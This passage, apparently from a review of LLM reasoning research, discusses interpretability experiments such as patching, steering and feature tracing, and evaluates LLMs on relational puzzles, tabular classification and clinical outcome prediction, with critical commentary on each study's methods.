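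One way to read activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes them as input. Given the activations for many patient notes, a probe might learn to tell whether each patient's eGFR is below 30. Its success would show that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The model might encode the eGFR because it appears in the note, yet still answer the question about metformin based on the word "diabetes".

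Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on particular activations by altering them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different prompt, from ablation, which sets it to zero or to an average. Suppose a model answers "safe" for a patient with an eGFR of 90 and "unsafe" for an otherwise identical patient with an eGFR of 25. A researcher then copies the output of one attention head from the second run into the first and changes nothing else. If the answer changes to "unsafe", that head carries information that can determine the answer. In steering, a related method, the researcher adds a vector that represents a concept and checks whether the answer shifts towards that concept.

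The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it credits patching with "definitive causal claims". An edit can push the network into a state that no real text would produce, and zeroing a head may break something that every answer needs. Careful experimenters therefore make the same edit to randomly chosen parts and compare the results. Even then, a part whose removal changes nothing may have a backup elsewhere in the network.

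### New names in familiar relations

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, asked whether LLMs build an internal map of the relationships they read about. They tested 11 open models with roughly 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the number of weights) in 14 settings. These included family trees, orderings such as age, equivalences, and positive and negative interactions like those in biological networks. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things and then asked about a relationship that followed from them. For example, if Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The rule behind this inference covers every family:

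∀x, y, z: daughter(y, x) ∧ daughter(z, y) → granddaughter(z, x)

The notation daughter(y, x) means that y is x's daughter. Models with more than about ten billion parameters inferred the unstated relationships in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. They had no examples to copy and no special training for the task.

To see how the models stored a relationship, Qin and colleagues used two prompts, one about Alice, Beth and Carol and the other about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. They replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve". The model then answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the first family, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. If the model had stored the relationship as a label on the name, such as "her mother is Daisy", the label would have moved with Eve.

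This suggests that the activations for a name contain one part for the name and another for its role. Qin and colleagues propose that the two parts simply add up:

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s)

Here a(n, s) stands for the activations when name n has role s. If the equation holds, moving from one role to another should change the activations by the same amount for every name:

a(n, s₂) − a(n, s₁) ≈ φ_role(s₂) − φ_role(s₁)

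They measured this difference with one name, then added it to the activations of a second name and subtracted it from those of a third. The model answered as if the second and third names had swapped roles. This held in most of the settings and models.

The models mostly stored each stated relationship as a separate link and combined the links only when a question required it. Qin and colleagues tested this by changing a prompt so that Beth was Alice's mother instead of her daughter, which would make Carol, Beth's daughter, Alice's sister. They then copied the activations for Carol's relationship to Beth from the changed prompt into the original. The model generally still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter, so the copied activations did not carry over Beth's changed relationship to Alice. Most exceptions were in the family trees.

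In a further edit, Qin and colleagues changed a few stored values to create what they call a false memory. The model then named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter, and no consistent family tree allows both. The model evidently looks up a relationship separately in each direction, which is one reason to accept the researchers' caution that their description of the network as a symbol-processing machine is approximate.

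These experiments are strong evidence against the view that LLMs only match content, because a random string has no learned associations that could suggest whose granddaughter it is. But the relations were familiar, and each problem had only two links. The metformin check also requires applying a known rule to new individuals, although a patient's notes contain many more facts, most of which have strong associations.

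### Why models make human mistakes

Studdiford and Lupyan claim that people and LLMs ordinarily reason by matching patterns, based on an experiment with 142 people and 46 LLMs. They wrote 433 short problems about moving objects, spills, heating and directions, each with two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Changing one word puts the soup on the table, which makes "colder" the right answer. Both people and models did well on the first version and poorly on the second. When the problem instead stated that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, people usually answered correctly.

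People's accuracy averaged 0.71, where guessing would score 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87, but some weaker models had patterns of right and wrong answers that were more like people's. The closest match was gemma-4-12b, which scored only 0.61. Its confidence in the right answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy across the types of problem. A second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same questions again, and even justified them, which suggests the mistakes were not just lapses of attention.

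Some changes of content should have made no difference. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people said the coffee would get colder, but when the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1 per cent said the stew would. The scoring is debatable, because a reader may reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only which answer was more likely.

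They then looked for the parts of the models that produce this behaviour. They tested attention heads, which they call neurons. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the relevant relation, and therefore the answer, and three that changed only the content. For example, "The painting is north of Ali" might become "the painting is south of Ali" in the first kind and "the mountain is north of Ali" in the second. They patched each head's activations from a variant into the original problem and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. A head counted as structure-sensitive if changing the relation had the larger effect, and as content-sensitive if changing the content did.

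The models had both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads. Studdiford and Lupyan set increasing numbers of them to zero and compared the models with people again. In gemma-4-12b, the correlation with human accuracy was on average about 0.20 lower after they removed content-sensitive heads than after they removed the same number of structure-sensitive heads. Removing structure-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance to people no more than removing random heads did. Fifteen models together showed the same pattern, with a difference of about 0.14.

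This supports the claim that reactions to content make these models resemble people. It is much weaker evidence about how models get answers right, because the effects on accuracy were smaller and inconsistent. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads reduced the preference for right answers slightly more than removing other heads. In gemma-4-12b, removing random heads reduced that preference more than removing either special group.

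The design of a follow-up by Studdiford and Lupyan also favours content-sensitive heads. It used sets of problems that differed only in an object, such as coffee or stew, so people's scores within a set could vary only because of the object. A head insensitive to the object could not predict that variation, so the content-sensitive heads were almost certain to predict it better. The main experiment varied both relation and content, which makes its result more informative.

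The experiment reveals least about the most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, because Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine their activations. They accept that they can draw no strong conclusion about whether such models use abstract world models. They suggest that these models may have learned to form abstractions better suited to each task. That is possible, but so is greater reliance on structure. One sign that DeepSeek-R1 still resembles the weaker models is that it wrote longer chains of thought on problems that people more often got wrong, even though it usually answered correctly.

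An LLM can also behave like people without relying on everyday associations. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave LLMs a task in which people learn an invented word from labelled examples. Under one rule, an object might be "wudsy" if it is the only medium-sized one in its set. Under another, it might be "wudsy" if it has the same shape as a yellow object, which requires the quantifier "there exists". LLMs matched the course of human learning at least as well as the best earlier models, which had logical operators built in. They also made different predictions about which rules people infer, so they were probably not just reproducing the earlier models' logic. This evidence is behavioural and does not identify the mechanism.

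### A diagnosis the prompt does not name

The best-known trace of a medical answer is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024 that is far behind current ones. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked for the one other symptom to check, the model chose visual disturbances. Its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention.

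A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network with 30 million features, many of which each respond to one recognisable concept. They traced which features activated which others. Features for pregnancy contributed most to a group of features for preeclampsia, followed by features for blood pressure and then those for the other findings. The preeclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a rival explanation of the pain, were also active.

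The substitute network only approximates the real one, so the researchers tested the trace by suppressing the preeclampsia features in Claude itself. Claude then preferred to ask about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis, instead of visual disturbances. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical discussion of the case, points out that if the model had parroted medical text, the connections should have run directly from the prompt to the answer. The suppression test is good evidence that the connections passed through a diagnosis instead.

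However, an intermediate diagnosis doesn't necessarily show that the model applied a rule, because two learned associations in a row, from pregnancy and high blood pressure to preeclampsia and from preeclampsia to visual disturbances, would produce the same trace. The case was also a textbook one. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their successes for publication. In other medical cases they found many heuristics working in parallel, some less clinically sound than others. When the model responded to a case of a man with fatigue and swollen ankles by asking about chest pain, they could not tell whether it had considered how well that symptom would distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery.

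Later clinical work has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The model flagged only 65 of the hazards, or 45 per cent. Yet a probe of its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98 per cent of the time.

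Basu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but fails to act on it. However, the probe's score may partly reflect who wrote each case. A physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real patient messages. A probe that only recognised which cases the physician wrote would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Also, the 98 per cent is an AUROC and the 45 per cent is a detection rate, so the gap between them does not measure unused knowledge.

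Their attempts to correct the model do not depend on that comparison. Setting the 20 features most associated with hazards to the levels typical of detected hazards corrected none of the 79 missed cases, but setting random features also did nothing, so the method may have been too weak to affect the model at all. The most successful intervention, which steered the model strongly towards its typical state when it detected hazards, corrected 19 missed cases but introduced errors in 4 that had been correct. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one diagnosis in one prompt, but reliably correcting a model's clinical errors is much harder. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), which searches models for concepts that medical experts have labelled, describes research on the internal mechanisms of clinical models as only beginning.

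### Which mechanism drives an answer

Abstract and content-bound mechanisms can coexist in one model and contribute to the same answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reached Austin partly through an internal step that represented Texas. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. But the trace also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The two kinds of mechanism may also share parts of a network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that the circuits models used to recall memorised, noisy training examples overlapped heavily with, and seemed to build on, the circuits they used to generalise.

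Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested what models do when an argument's logical structure conflicts with its content. They used 1,280 syllogisms, some with true conclusions and some with false ones. For example, "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs" imply that some dogs are cats. The inference is valid if canines exist, but the conclusion is absurd. When it answered immediately, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61 per cent of those with an implausible one. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, its accuracy was 35 percentage points higher when the conclusion's plausibility matched the argument's validity.

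In the model's activations, the direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" was similar to the plausibility direction, which separates "true" from "false". Steering along the plausibility direction in certain late layers flipped many of the model's judgements about validity.

Writing out the steps changed which of the two mattered more. A chain of thought reduced the effect from 35 points to about 10 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 to 1 in the newer Qwen3-14B. Across the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, the two directions were about as similar with a chain of thought as without one. The written steps therefore seem to help the model answer by structure without removing the entanglement, though nobody has yet shown how. This may partly explain why reasoning models do so much better on logic puzzles.

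The prompt also affects how strongly an abstract mechanism acts. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied a task in which a model sees triples of arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB and completes a new one. After one example, Gemma 2-2B, a very small model, completed only 17 per cent of the ABA patterns correctly. Wessel then took the activations of the heads that handle the rule from a run with ten examples and patched them into the run with one, which raised accuracy to 88 per cent. When the model saw two words and no examples, it repeated the first word if she inserted the activations for ABA and the second if she inserted those for ABB. The network already contained the mechanism for the rule, but a single example activated it too weakly, so the 17 per cent score understated what the model could do.

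Wessel also patched in activations from prompts that shared no words with the target. In Llama 3.1-8B, the heads that carry the rule worked just as well this way. In Gemma, they kept only about two-thirds of their effect on ABA patterns, and in Qwen 3-4B about half. So in Gemma and Qwen, some of what these heads carried was tied to particular words, even though the words have no bearing on the answer in this task.

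Whether a model acquires an abstract mechanism depends heavily on its training data, as Li and Webb (2026) found in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. To test for an abstract mechanism, they altered only the activations that represented a token's role and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. The network switched 98 per cent of the time if any token could fill either role during training, but almost never if each token always appeared in the same role, because it had then learned which tokens went with which role. More varied training data generally made switching more frequent. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the network switched 5 per cent of the time after training on two rules and 95 per cent after training on ten.

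Both kinds of network scored near the maximum on new problems like those in training. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the tokens, networks that had learned fixed roles from a small vocabulary failed, while networks with a large vocabulary still succeeded, even when every token had kept one role throughout training. A model that has learned to associate metformin with safety could fail in the same way on patients like the woman whose eGFR is 25.

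## Predicting an outcome from a table of measurements

The logic puzzles state every rule the solver needs, but hospitals often have to predict a patient's outcome from measurements without knowing an exact rule that connects the two. They do have records of past patients' measurements and outcomes. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples like these to sort new cases into classes. Good classifiers for tables have existed for decades and need little computing power, so they are a demanding baseline for LLMs.

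### A whole table in one prompt

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from February 2026, entire tables as text. Each prompt contained the measurements and labels for the training rows and the measurements for the test rows. Claude had to return a class for every test row, without tools, within 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds. The columns were numbered rather than named, so nothing in the prompt indicated that a column held, say, blood pressure.

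They began with 19 small tables, 17 of them standard real datasets and two synthetic. They split each table into fifths, trained on four and tested on the other, and repeated this until they had 25 results per table. Eight baselines saw the same splits. Among them were nearest neighbours, which gives a new row the label of the most similar training rows, logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and random forest, which combines many decision trees. To compare tables of different difficulty, they rescaled accuracy:

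score = (accuracy − majority accuracy) / (best baseline accuracy − majority accuracy)

Majority accuracy is the accuracy a program gets by always predicting the most common class. If 60 per cent of patients are healthy, majority accuracy is 60 per cent. If the best baseline classifies 90 per cent of all patients correctly, a model that classifies 75 per cent correctly scores 0.5, because 75 is halfway between 60 and 90.

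### Tables the model already knew

Many of these datasets have appeared in textbooks and tutorials for years, so Claude might have remembered the answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for this with a memorisation probe. They removed every row of one class from the training data and asked about the removed rows. The iris dataset, for example, describes 150 flowers of three species. A classifier that has seen only two of the species can only answer with one of those two, so it gets every flower of the third wrong. All eight baselines scored zero. Claude gave the missing label almost every time for the iris and breast cancer tables, and often for a table of wines and one of banknotes.

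Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped these four tables, concluding that Claude had memorised them. But Claude may instead have used their standard prompt to guess the labels, since it mentioned class 0 and class 1 and specified that labels start from 0. If the training rows in the breast cancer table showed only one label, a model could guess that test rows unlike them belonged to the missing class.

For iris and wine, though, there is separate evidence that older models had memorised the tables. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 could reproduce both in full. It also found that small changes to the numbers and format lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by an average of 6 percentage points on memorised tables but made no difference on new ones. The paper did not test the breast cancer table. Dropping that table was still the cautious choice, because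 a correct answer from memory or a lucky guess about labels would not show that Claude had learned from the rows.

Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped four more tables because no baseline beat always guessing the most common outcome, which they took to mean that there was nothing to learn. One was a heart disease table with five grades of illness. Another lists finished games of tic-tac-toe and does have something to learn, because the player with the crosses has won if there is a line of three crosses. Dropping that table removed a case where a method that found the rule could have beaten every method based on resemblance. Eleven tables remained, with 4 to 60 columns.

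### Four explanations that failed

Garnelo and Czarnecki considered five possible causes of poor performance and designed a test for each.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Shift one class until the two no longer overlap | Baselines succeeded, but Claude scored only about 0.4 |
| Text hides the columns of a table | Include the correct answer as one of the columns | Claude found and copied it, even among 60 others |
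| Long decimals are hard to read | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
| The prompt asks for too many answers | Ask about half or a quarter of the test rows at a time | Scores stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42 |
| The table has too many columns | Rewrite the table with more or fewer columns | Claude got worse as the number of columns rose |

The test with the answer column is the most useful of the four rejections. It shows that Claude can read a wide table and find the right cell, so its errors elsewhere come from how it uses the numbers. Copying one column is also much easier than combining evidence from many.

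The test with fewer rows rules out less than it seems to. The widest table, of sonar echoes, has 208 rows and 60 columns. Finding the nearest neighbour of each of its 42 test rows means comparing them with 166 training rows in 60 columns:

42 × 166 × 60 = 418,320 differences

Even a quarter of the test rows requires more than 100,000 calculations, too many to write out in 16,000 tokens. So the test shows that the number of answers per prompt isn't the limit, but it doesn't show whether the amount of calculation is.

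### Rewriting two columns as sixteen

Wide tables differ from narrow ones in many ways besides their width. To change only the number of columns, Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection, which replaces the original columns with random mixtures of them. Suppose a table has two informative columns, x₁ and x₂, and a row belongs to class 1 whenever x₁ is greater than x₂. Random weights turn these into sixteen new columns:

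- z₁ = 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂
- z₂ = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂
- z₃ = 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂
- and so on, up to z₁₆ = 0.6x₁ + 0.9x₂

A row with x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4 becomes 5.6, 4.6, 3.4 and so on, ending with 7.2. Because z₁ − z₂ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂), a row still belongs to class 1 exactly when z₁ is greater than z₂. The sixteen columns contain the same information as the original two, and the classes are no harder to tell apart in principle. But to someone who sees only the new table, all sixteen numbers in a row look relevant.

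Garnelo and Czarnecki spread simple two-column tables over 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 columns. Claude's accuracy fell quickly, while every baseline stayed level or improved. They also projected the eleven benchmark tables onto 1, 2, 4 and more columns, up to each table's original number. Projecting onto fewer columns loses information, so here the wider tables gave every method more to work with. Claude was the only one of the nine methods that lost accuracy as columns were added. From about 16 columns, it did no better on most of the tables than always guessing the most common outcome, and sometimes did worse. The trend was noisy, with a correlation of −0.21 between the number of columns and the score.

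One of the synthetic tables is especially informative because it contains no noise. A single rule covers all its rows:

For every row x, if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > 0, then x belongs to class 1.

The weights w are the same for all rows, and d is the number of columns. Claude failed on this table too as d grew, although the table followed an exact and fairly short rule. In 2024, Bordt and colleagues had already seen GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do worse on wider tables when they removed the column names and standardised the numbers.

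### What Claude's answers resembled

Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 60 labelled points in two-dimensional patterns such as spirals, rings and checkerboards, asked it to label a grid of 400 points, and compared its labels with those of 252 classical models. The closest match was a Gaussian process, a method in which each labelled point influences the area around it. It agreed with Claude on 91.6 per cent of the grid. A method that copies the label of the nearest labelled point agreed on 91.0 per cent. Qwen3-235B, an open model that they tested only on these patterns, also most closely matched distance-based methods.

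This is almost purely generalising by degree of resemblance, since a new point's label depends on which examples lie nearby. It also improves on earlier models. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes LLMs with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters that produced fragmented maps even when a straight line separated the two classes.

On the eleven benchmark tables, none of the 252 models agreed with Claude on more than 64.8 per cent of predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested whether Claude behaved like an ordinary classifier that predicts the majority class more often when tables have more columns. They replaced a growing share of each model's answers with the majority class, which raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points.

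The drop from 91.6 to 64.8 per cent probably overstates how much Claude's method changes. Each point on the map is the majority vote of ten answers, which removes much of the randomness in Claude's output, whereas the figure for the tables uses single answers. A model that guesses between classes at random would also agree poorly with every classifier, and answers that default to the majority class don't imitate random guessing. Garnelo and Czarnecki accept that Claude may be guessing in some structured way.

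For each of the 20 two-dimensional patterns, the researchers also asked Claude to predict 40 new points and write its rule as a line of code. They then drew the boundary that the code implied. Claude's stated rule failed to match the data in 14 of the 20 tasks. In four of those, its predictions were largely right, so it cannot have been following the rule it gave. In the other ten, its predictions were wrong as well. This counts against the claim that Claude can handle two columns, although asking for a rule may have made the task harder, and Claude attempted each pattern only once.

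### How far the result reaches

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model, which several newer models have since surpassed. The eleven tables were small, with at most 690 rows each, partly because long prompts are expensive. The researchers estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, more than Claude can read at once. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, a company that sells models built for tables, which she and Czarnecki recommend in the paper. They published their exact prompt and settings, so others can check the result.

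One earlier experiment is evidence against the title's suggestion that LLMs fail at this task by nature. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open LLM, on about three million synthetic tables with 5 to 50 columns. The model then classified real tables it had never seen, from text alone, without code or column names. With 8 to 512 labelled examples in the prompt, its accuracy was on average within 2 per cent of a random forest's, and it kept rising up to 1,024 examples. Dong and colleagues also rescaled every number to an integer from 0 to 999 and combined answers from several orderings of the table, so the extra training may not account for all of this accuracy. Still, a network that reads numbers as text can learn to handle wide tables, though ordinary training apparently gives it little practice.

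### When the model can run code

LLMs avoid most of this failure when they can run code, because they can then train a conventional classifier. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) gave coding agents, which are LLMs that write and run programs, 250 training rows from each of seven tables. Claude Opus 5 misclassified 23.0 per cent of new cases, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 misclassified 28.1 per cent. SLIPPER, a 1999 method that was the best of 12 conventional learners with readable models, misclassified 24.3 per cent. The agents often wrote a search program and used what it found, instead of working out rules from the rows themselves.

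*TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on 51 datasets. Its agent used Gemini 3.8 Flash and had six hours per dataset to train any models it chose. The paper rates each method with an Elo score, a measure from chess that depends on how often one method beats another.

| Method | Elo score |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, tuned | 1360 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1420 |
| Coding agent, free to train any model | 1469 |
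| AutoGluon 1.3, four hours | 1490 |
| TabFM alone | 1785 |
| Coding agent preparing the data for TabFM | 1980 |

XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used methods based on decision trees, and AutoGluon combines many models automatically. TabFM is a network trained only on synthetic tables by Google, where Fu and colleagues work. The agent performed about as well as strong conventional software but well below TabFM, which was built for this task. It was most useful when it prepared data for TabFM, especially when the columns had meaningful names. On those datasets, its preparation lowered TabFM's error by 7 to 8 per cent, compared with 2 to 3 per cent on the others. The agent could apply known formulas to a column called "frequency" but not to one without a meaningful name.

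Neither team repeated Garnelo and Czarnecki's experiment with the LLM allowed to run code. It is also hard to say how much an LLM has learned from a table when it ran a program that learned from the table instead.

### Rules that an LLM writes and a program applies

Kumar and colleagues built a system called CLIPPER in which an LLM reads the rows and proposes rules, and a program does the counting.

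1. The program picks up to 100 training rows, favouring those that the rules so far get wrong.
2. The LLM reads these rows and writes one rule, such as a combination of age and income limits, as a short piece of code.
3. The program applies the rule to all the training rows and gives it a weight. If the rule covers rows of the target class with a total weight of p and other rows with a total weight of q, its own weight is about ½ log(p/q). The program discards rules that don't help.
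4. After several rounds, the program classifies a new case by adding up the weights of the rules that apply to it and a default weight, which is the same for every case.

For example, a rule with p = 0.30 and q = 0.10 gets a weight of about 0.55, and one with p equal to q gets zero.

With 1,200 training rows, the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached an error of 22.5 per cent by writing one rule at a time. When SLIPPER's search wrote the rules from samples of the same size, the error was 23.4 per cent. The LLM did worse when it had to write the whole classifier in response to a single prompt. Its error was then 24.8 per cent, against 22.4 per cent for one rule at a time, with a counting tool in both cases. When SLIPPER could search all 2,000 rows of a larger training set, its error was lower than the LLM's, at 21.3 per cent against 22.2 per cent.

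Some of the LLM's accuracy depended on the meaning of the column names. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names with meaningless codes, the error on eight tables rose from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent. This rise was modest, so most of the accuracy did not depend on the names.

The single-prompt approach did worse in a medical test. Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, used a well-known table of 303 patients and kept 61 for testing. They gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the training rows and asked once for a short list of if-then rules, which they converted into code without changes. The prompt told the models to avoid outside medical knowledge and statistical optimisation. Sonnet's rules were right for 80.3 per cent of the test patients and GPT-4o's for 70.5 per cent. Six conventional classifiers scored between 86.9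 and 90.2 per cent.

These figures don't support a fair comparison. The random forest reportedly found every patient with disease, and 82.9 per cent of those it flagged had it. Its accuracy was 90.2 per cent on 61 patients, which means 29 had the disease. The same calculation gives 33 for either set of LLM rules. So the researchers cannot have scored the rules and the conventional classifiers on the same labels, although they describe a single test set.

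One of GPT-4o's rules predicts no disease for some patients who get chest pain during exercise. Another predicts no disease when exercise causes a large ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace that suggests poor blood flow. Alaswad and colleagues write that the rules match medical intuition, but doctors read both findings as warning signs. Rules that are backwards could hardly be right for 70 or 80 per cent of patients unless the labels were backwards too. If they were, the experiment unintentionally shows a strength of the models, which followed the data, as the prompt had asked, even where it contradicted the medical knowledge in their training text.

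### One patient at a time

In a hospital, an LLM would more likely see one patient's record, with the measurements named, than a table of several hundred anonymous rows. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 LLMs, 5 older language models and 11 conventional methods on patient records. The records came from two versions of MIMIC, a public database from a Boston hospital, and from 485 COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and the remaining length of stay. For structured records, the optimised prompt listed each measurement with its unit and normal range.

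The table gives AUROC scores multiplied by 100, so random guessing would score 50. The scores come from the published study and from an earlier preprint by Zhu, Gao and colleagues.

| Task | LLM | Trained on ten patients | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, from notes on the first day | DeepSeek-R1: 90.8 | – | GatorTron: 88.0 |
| Readmission, from discharge summaries | o3-mini-high: 87.6 | – | GatorTron: 76.0 |
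| Death, from MIMIC structured records | GPT-4o: 86.0 | AdaCare: 80.0 | AdaCare: 94.3 |
| Readmission, from MIMIC structured records | DeepSeek-R1: 73.9 | ConCare: 70.3 | LSTM: 82.5 |
| Death, from Tongji structured records | GPT-4o: 96.8 | CatBoost: 99.4 | Random forest: 99.2 |

GatorTron is an older medical language model that Zhu and colleagues trained further for each task. AdaCare, ConCare and LSTM are neural networks that process measurements taken from a patient over time.

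The LLMs did best on written notes. On structured records from MIMIC, they beat conventional methods trained on only ten patients but lost to those trained on thousands. In the Tongji data, the outcome was so easy to predict that conventional methods beat the LLMs after training on just ten patients. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend LLMs for notes and for situations with little data, such as a new disease, and specialised models for structured records with plenty of data.

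That advice is reasonable, but some of the scores behind it are not very reliable. Each test set had only 200 patients, and only 20 died in the one with first-day notes, so a lead of 90.8 over 88.0 could easily be chance. GPT-4o scored 86.0 with worked examples in its prompt but 76.2 without them. It also beat decision-tree methods trained on all the data, which scored between 52 and 71. But networks trained on the same records scored between 92 and 94, and such a wide gap suggests that the trees received the data in an unsuitable form.

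Discharge summaries gave the highest scores, up to 97.9 for predicting death. Doctors write these summaries after the outcome, so the task is closer to recognising the outcome than forecasting it. Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "deceased", but a summary can reveal a death in other ways, for example by listing no follow-up appointments. They acknowledge the problem and describe this task as document classification.

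Length of stay was the LLMs' worst task. In the preprint, GPT-4o's predictions for the Tongji patients, whose stays averaged about 7 days, were off by about 15 days on average. CatBoost, a decision-tree method, was off by about 4 days after training on ten patients. A model can use a few local examples to estimate how long a particular hospital kept its patients in early 2020, which it can't work out from medical knowledge.

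The results for combined data are the most direct test of how well a model integrates evidence. In predicting death, GPT-5 scored 97.6 from discharge summaries, 81.3 from structured records and 92.0 from both, so adding the records to the summaries lowered its score. Adding them also lowered its score for readmission, from 86.3 to 73.8. A trained network that combined the two sources scored 95.6 for predicting death, slightly more than the best model that used records alone. The leaks in the summaries complicate the comparison, because any added data could distract a model from such easy clues. Even so, a system that weighted each piece of evidence properly would not do worse with more evidence.

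Five clinicians also assessed the LLMs' written reasoning. The most common error in false alarms was a wrong or invented fact, which the clinicians found in 28 per cent of 60 cases. Zhu and colleagues add that when the models missed a bad outcome, they had identified the right risk factors but underestimated their combined effect. This claim would fit the results for combined data well, but it rests on a single case.

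A larger benchmark supports the advice about small datasets. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on 32 real tables. With no labelled examples, several small and medium-sized LLMs did nearly as well as TabPFN-3 Plus, a network built for tables, did with 16 labelled examples. The LLMs needed both a description of the task and the column names, and with only one of these they could do worse than with neither. On tables that included free text, the LLMs did better without examples than TabPFN-3 Plus did with 16.

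Grushina and colleagues also report that the advantage disappears above an intrinsic dimension of about 9. Intrinsic dimension counts the independent ways in which rows vary, so two columns rewritten as sixteen still have an intrinsic dimension of 2. This limit therefore differs from the one Garnelo and Czarnecki found. It is also less certain, because it comes from synthetic tables on which the LLMs never scored much above 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5. Even to get those scores, the researchers in effect used the answers to choose the better direction for each ranking, reversing any that scored below 0.5.

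### Logic, statistics or calculation

Claude's failure on wide tables is best described as poor statistical estimation without tools, in models that have had little practice at it, and not mainly as a failure of logic. The puzzles came with a rule to apply, but here Claude had to estimate a rule from examples and then work out the answer for each row. Newer models do both about as well as conventional software when they can use code, and a much smaller model can manage without code after suitable training.

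It is unclear how much of the difficulty is plain arithmetic. CLIPPER suggests that LLMs can spot useful patterns in a hundred rows of text if a program does the counting and weighing, so arithmetic could be what they lack. Garnelo and Czarnecki could help settle this by giving Claude the 32 weights of their noise-free table and asking it to classify new rows. Success would mean that the obstacle was estimating the weights, while failure would mean that Claude cannot compute even a known 32-term rule unaided.

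The metformin check is easier than predicting an outcome from a wide table, because doctors already know the cut-off and the model only has to compare two numbers. A model could therefore pass the check even if it failed on every wide table.

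## Checking drug, dose and diagnosis together

The metformin check comes from a test that Jullien and colleagues designed to measure medical knowledge separately from the ability to use it. Nearly all the models recognised the drug's danger when a question named it, but they usually gave the wrong answer when they had to bring up the danger themselves.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

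The test is a form of natural language inference. A model reads a premise and a statement and chooses one of three labels:

- Entailment: the statement is true in every situation where the premise is true.
- Contradiction: the statement is false in every situation where the premise is true.
- Neutral: the premise leaves the statement open.

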